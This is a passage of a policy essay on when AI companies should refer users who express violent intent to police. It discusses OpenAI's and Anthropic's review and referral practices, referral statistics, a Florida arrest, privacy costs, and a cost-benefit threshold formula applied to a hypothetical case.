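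We can't know whether a referral would have prevented the killings. The police had already dealt with the attacker over mental health concerns, so a report from OpenAI might have prompted them to act or might have added little to what they knew. They would have had about eight months to act. When a professional clearly warned the police about Poddar, they spoke to him and let him go.

The case does show a weakness in banning people. A ban stops someone from using the assistant to plan an attack, but it also ends any chance that the assistant will calm them down. The company can no longer see what they say, unless it finds any new account they open. If a user is dangerous enough to ban for violence, the company should at least decide who else might help before it shuts the account.

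### A looser threshold and 200 referrals

OpenAI set out its procedure in April 2026. Automated systems flag conversations, and trained staff read them in context. The staff dismiss the case, ban the user or pass the case on for deeper investigation. Investigators assess the risk using structured criteria, with help from mental health and behavioural experts in difficult cases. The company tells the police if there is an "imminent and credible" risk to others.

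Those are the same words OpenAI used for its threshold in June 2025, but a user no longer has to state a target, means and timing to meet it. That seems right, because a person can be close to violence without describing a plan to a chatbot. But the change leaves more to the judgement of whoever reads the conversation, and users can no longer tell much from the published wording about what would lead to a referral. They can appeal against a ban, but OpenAI describes no way to contest a referral.

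On 30 October, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals between July and September, or over two a day. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that it didn't disclose the countries involved, the number of arrests, the figure for any earlier quarter, or how many users or conversations the referrals came from. With the 500 million weekly users ChatGPT had in spring 2025, 200 referrals would be one for every 2.5 million users. This could mean OpenAI is admirably restrained or that it misses most dangerous cases.

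OpenAI also claimed that its referrals were "disrupting violent plots", and linked to two news reports in support. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida, and the other was about a Brazilian farmer accused of spending two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian government. The authorities held him for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. That means his detention began around 20 June, so his case can't be one of the 200 referrals that began in July.

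If the accusation is true, the referral may have saved a child's life. The farmer's lawyer denies the accusation and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what his client typed, without ChatGPT's replies. That would be a serious omission, because a message like "Yes, on Saturday" could be answering whether the user plans to hurt someone or whether he plans to see his family.

OpenAI is also adding a response short of telling the police. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when a user seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming someone, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. Looking for fixation makes sense because persistent violent thoughts seem to be a worse sign than passing ones, and ending the chat might interrupt the user's brooding. But violent thoughts can also be a sign of mistreatment,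 and the assistant might end the chat whenever a boy talks about his father beating him. Before ending the chat, it should ask whether he is safe and tell him whom he can call.

### The Florida woman's "diary"

At 5:10 a.m. on 26 September 2026, a woman in Florida allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" her county sheriff's office. At 1:07 the next morning, she wrote that she had a new gun. *'You are never truly anonymous'* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on the arrest report and local news, says that Anthropic's monitoring picked up the messages, a human team reviewed them, and the company told the police. Deputies arrested her at home without incident. According to the sheriff, she later said that she uses AI like a "diary".

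Prosecutors charged her with making a written threat of a mass shooting, though the charge doesn't establish that she meant what she wrote. It carries up to 15 years in prison, according to International Business Times UK's *Florida Woman Faces Up to 15 Years* (2026), and booking records list a bond of $10,000. The court scheduled her arraignment, the hearing where a defendant answers the charge, for 2 November.

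On the reported facts, Anthropic's decision to refer her to the police looks defensible, because she had named a target and said she had the means. Her explanation may well be true, since many people write in a diary about things they would never do. But attackers sometimes confide in a diary too, so her explanation doesn't show that she was harmless.

The prosecution is harder to defend if she had no plan. The Florida law covers threats sent in any way that another person might see. If that includes a private conversation with an assistant, her words could be a crime even though she didn't send them to anyone at the sheriff's office. Companies present referral as a way to prevent violence, but they don't control what the police do with a report. A company deciding whether to refer a user in Florida should consider that the police could arrest the user for what they typed.

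Some officials want companies to report more threats. ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) reports that 21 American prosecutors wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others on 3 December 2026. They asked the companies to have people review high-risk conversations involving firearms, and to refer serious threats to the police or to mental health crisis teams. They also want a "crisis protocol" for users who mention guns and show violent or suicidal intent. Users couldn't switch it off by claiming to be role playing.

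The prosecutors complain that OpenAI has no mandatory policy of alerting the police. OpenAI says it notifies the police of imminent and credible risks, but it wrote that policy and can change it. The most useful part of the prosecutors' letter is its mention of crisis teams, because a mental health worker at the door is less likely than an armed officer to frighten someone who only needed to talk. People who threaten others are also often a danger to themselves.

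### People who stop confiding

A user loses some privacy before anyone calls the police, because somebody has to read the conversation first. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a former reviewer who felt that she read people's diaries for a living, on a team too small to keep up. If a reviewer opens a conversation only after the attack, the user loses privacy without anyone gaining much safety. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, used leaked documents to show that people were also reading ChatGPT users' prompts, some containing sensitive personal details, to improve OpenAI's models. Users who accept having their chats read to protect the public don't have that reason to accept it for improving models.

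A promise to report dangerous people may leave more of them with nobody to talk to. This argument, which is Justice Clark's, is a better defense of privacy than the claim that a secret matters more than a life. A man who has begun to fear what he might do might tell an assistant because it isn't a person. If he thinks it will send the police, he may say nothing, and then it can't urge him to give his gun to a friend.

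A user who is being monitored may also switch to another chatbot. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, notes that users have almost endless chatbots to choose from, and some models run on a person's own computer, where no company can read the conversations. People carefully planning an attack have the strongest reason to switch, while someone who is merely upset probably won't think of it. Over time, monitoring could therefore catch fewer planners and a larger share of people who were only venting. Nobody has shown that this is happening, and many attackers are careless; the Tumbler Ridge attacker went back to ChatGPT after OpenAI had banned her.

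A less drastic option is to contact someone the user has chosen. In April, OpenAI said it would soon let adults name a trusted contact, whom it could notify if the user seemed to need support. The woman could have named a friend in March, when she and her brother were on reasonable terms. A call from that friend on Friday night might help more than a visit from an officer, and the woman would have agreed to it in advance. But a friend can't protect the brother if the woman is determined to hurt him, and he has no say in whom she names.

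### What a threshold depends on

These considerations fit into a simple rule. A company should refer a user if:

p × s × A > (1 − p) × W + C

- p is the chance that the user will attack someone if nobody intervenes.
- s is the chance that a referral would stop the attack.
- A is the harm the attack would do.
- W is the harm a referral does to a user who was never going to attack anyone.
- C is the harm done when other people confide less because companies make referrals like this one.

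Suppose an attack is 1,000 times as bad as a wrongful referral, and a referral stops one attack in five. If referrals don't deter other people from confiding, the company should refer anyone whose chance of attacking is above about one in 200. If they do, and the lost confidences do three times as much harm as a wrongful referral, the threshold rises to about one in 50. If nobody is deterred but the police stop only one attack in fifty, the threshold is one in 21. These numbers are invented, and reasonable people would choose different ones, especially for the harm done by an attack and by a wrongful referral.

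The companies could help replace the guesses with evidence. To estimate p, they would need to know what the police found when following up referrals, such as a weapon, a written plan or no evidence of a threat. They would also need to know about users just below the threshold. If half of the 200 people OpenAI referred had real plans, many of those it narrowly decided not to refer probably did too, and the threshold is too high. Tracking those users through police records would itself invade their privacy. It would be less intrusive to publish how often, after a known attack, the company found that staff had already reviewed the attacker's account and decided against a referral.

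To estimate s, researchers could use data on how long a referral takes from the first alarming message and what the police do with it. To estimate W, they could count the people whom the police injured, detained or charged and who turned out to have had no plan. They could estimate C by asking people, before and after a widely reported arrest, what they no longer tell an assistant. The companies should also publish how many conversations their systems flag and how many of those a person reads, since users lose privacy at that stage too.

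OpenAI has not made any of these figures public, though it evidently could count them. Its *Trust & transparency* page gives exact numbers for the first half of 2026, including 126,597 reports about child exploitation and 28 emergency requests from governments for user data, but none for violence referrals. The company has promised a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027. According to Rijo, it has not committed to including referral counts by country or the number of chats that ChatGPT ends.

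### The message about Saturday

Nobody at the company should have read the woman's first message, because she was angry with her brother and wanted to write a letter, like many other people that night. The request for his address might justify an automated flag. After the fourth message, a person should read the whole conversation, not just a safety summary, well before Saturday.

The reviewer should first read her answer when the assistant asked whether she was thinking of hurting him or herself. If she wrote that she will tell the whole family what he did over lunch, and nothing else contradicts her, the reviewer should close the case. If she wrote that she will make sure he never walks again, the company should call the police, even though she hasn't mentioned a weapon.

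The case is hardest if she never replied. She may have gone to bed. Even with the signs of planning in her last two messages, the chance that she will attack her brother is probably low, but it may well be above one in 50, and he could die. A referral seems justified, provided the company asks for something milder than an arrest. The draft complaint contains his name and his firm's address, so an officer could phone him at work on Friday and ask whether he feels safe. A crisis team could visit her.

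The company should send the assistant's replies along with her messages. Otherwise the officer would see that she had demanded her brother's address and named a day, but not that the assistant had offered her lawful ways to pursue him or asked her a question she hadn't yet answered.
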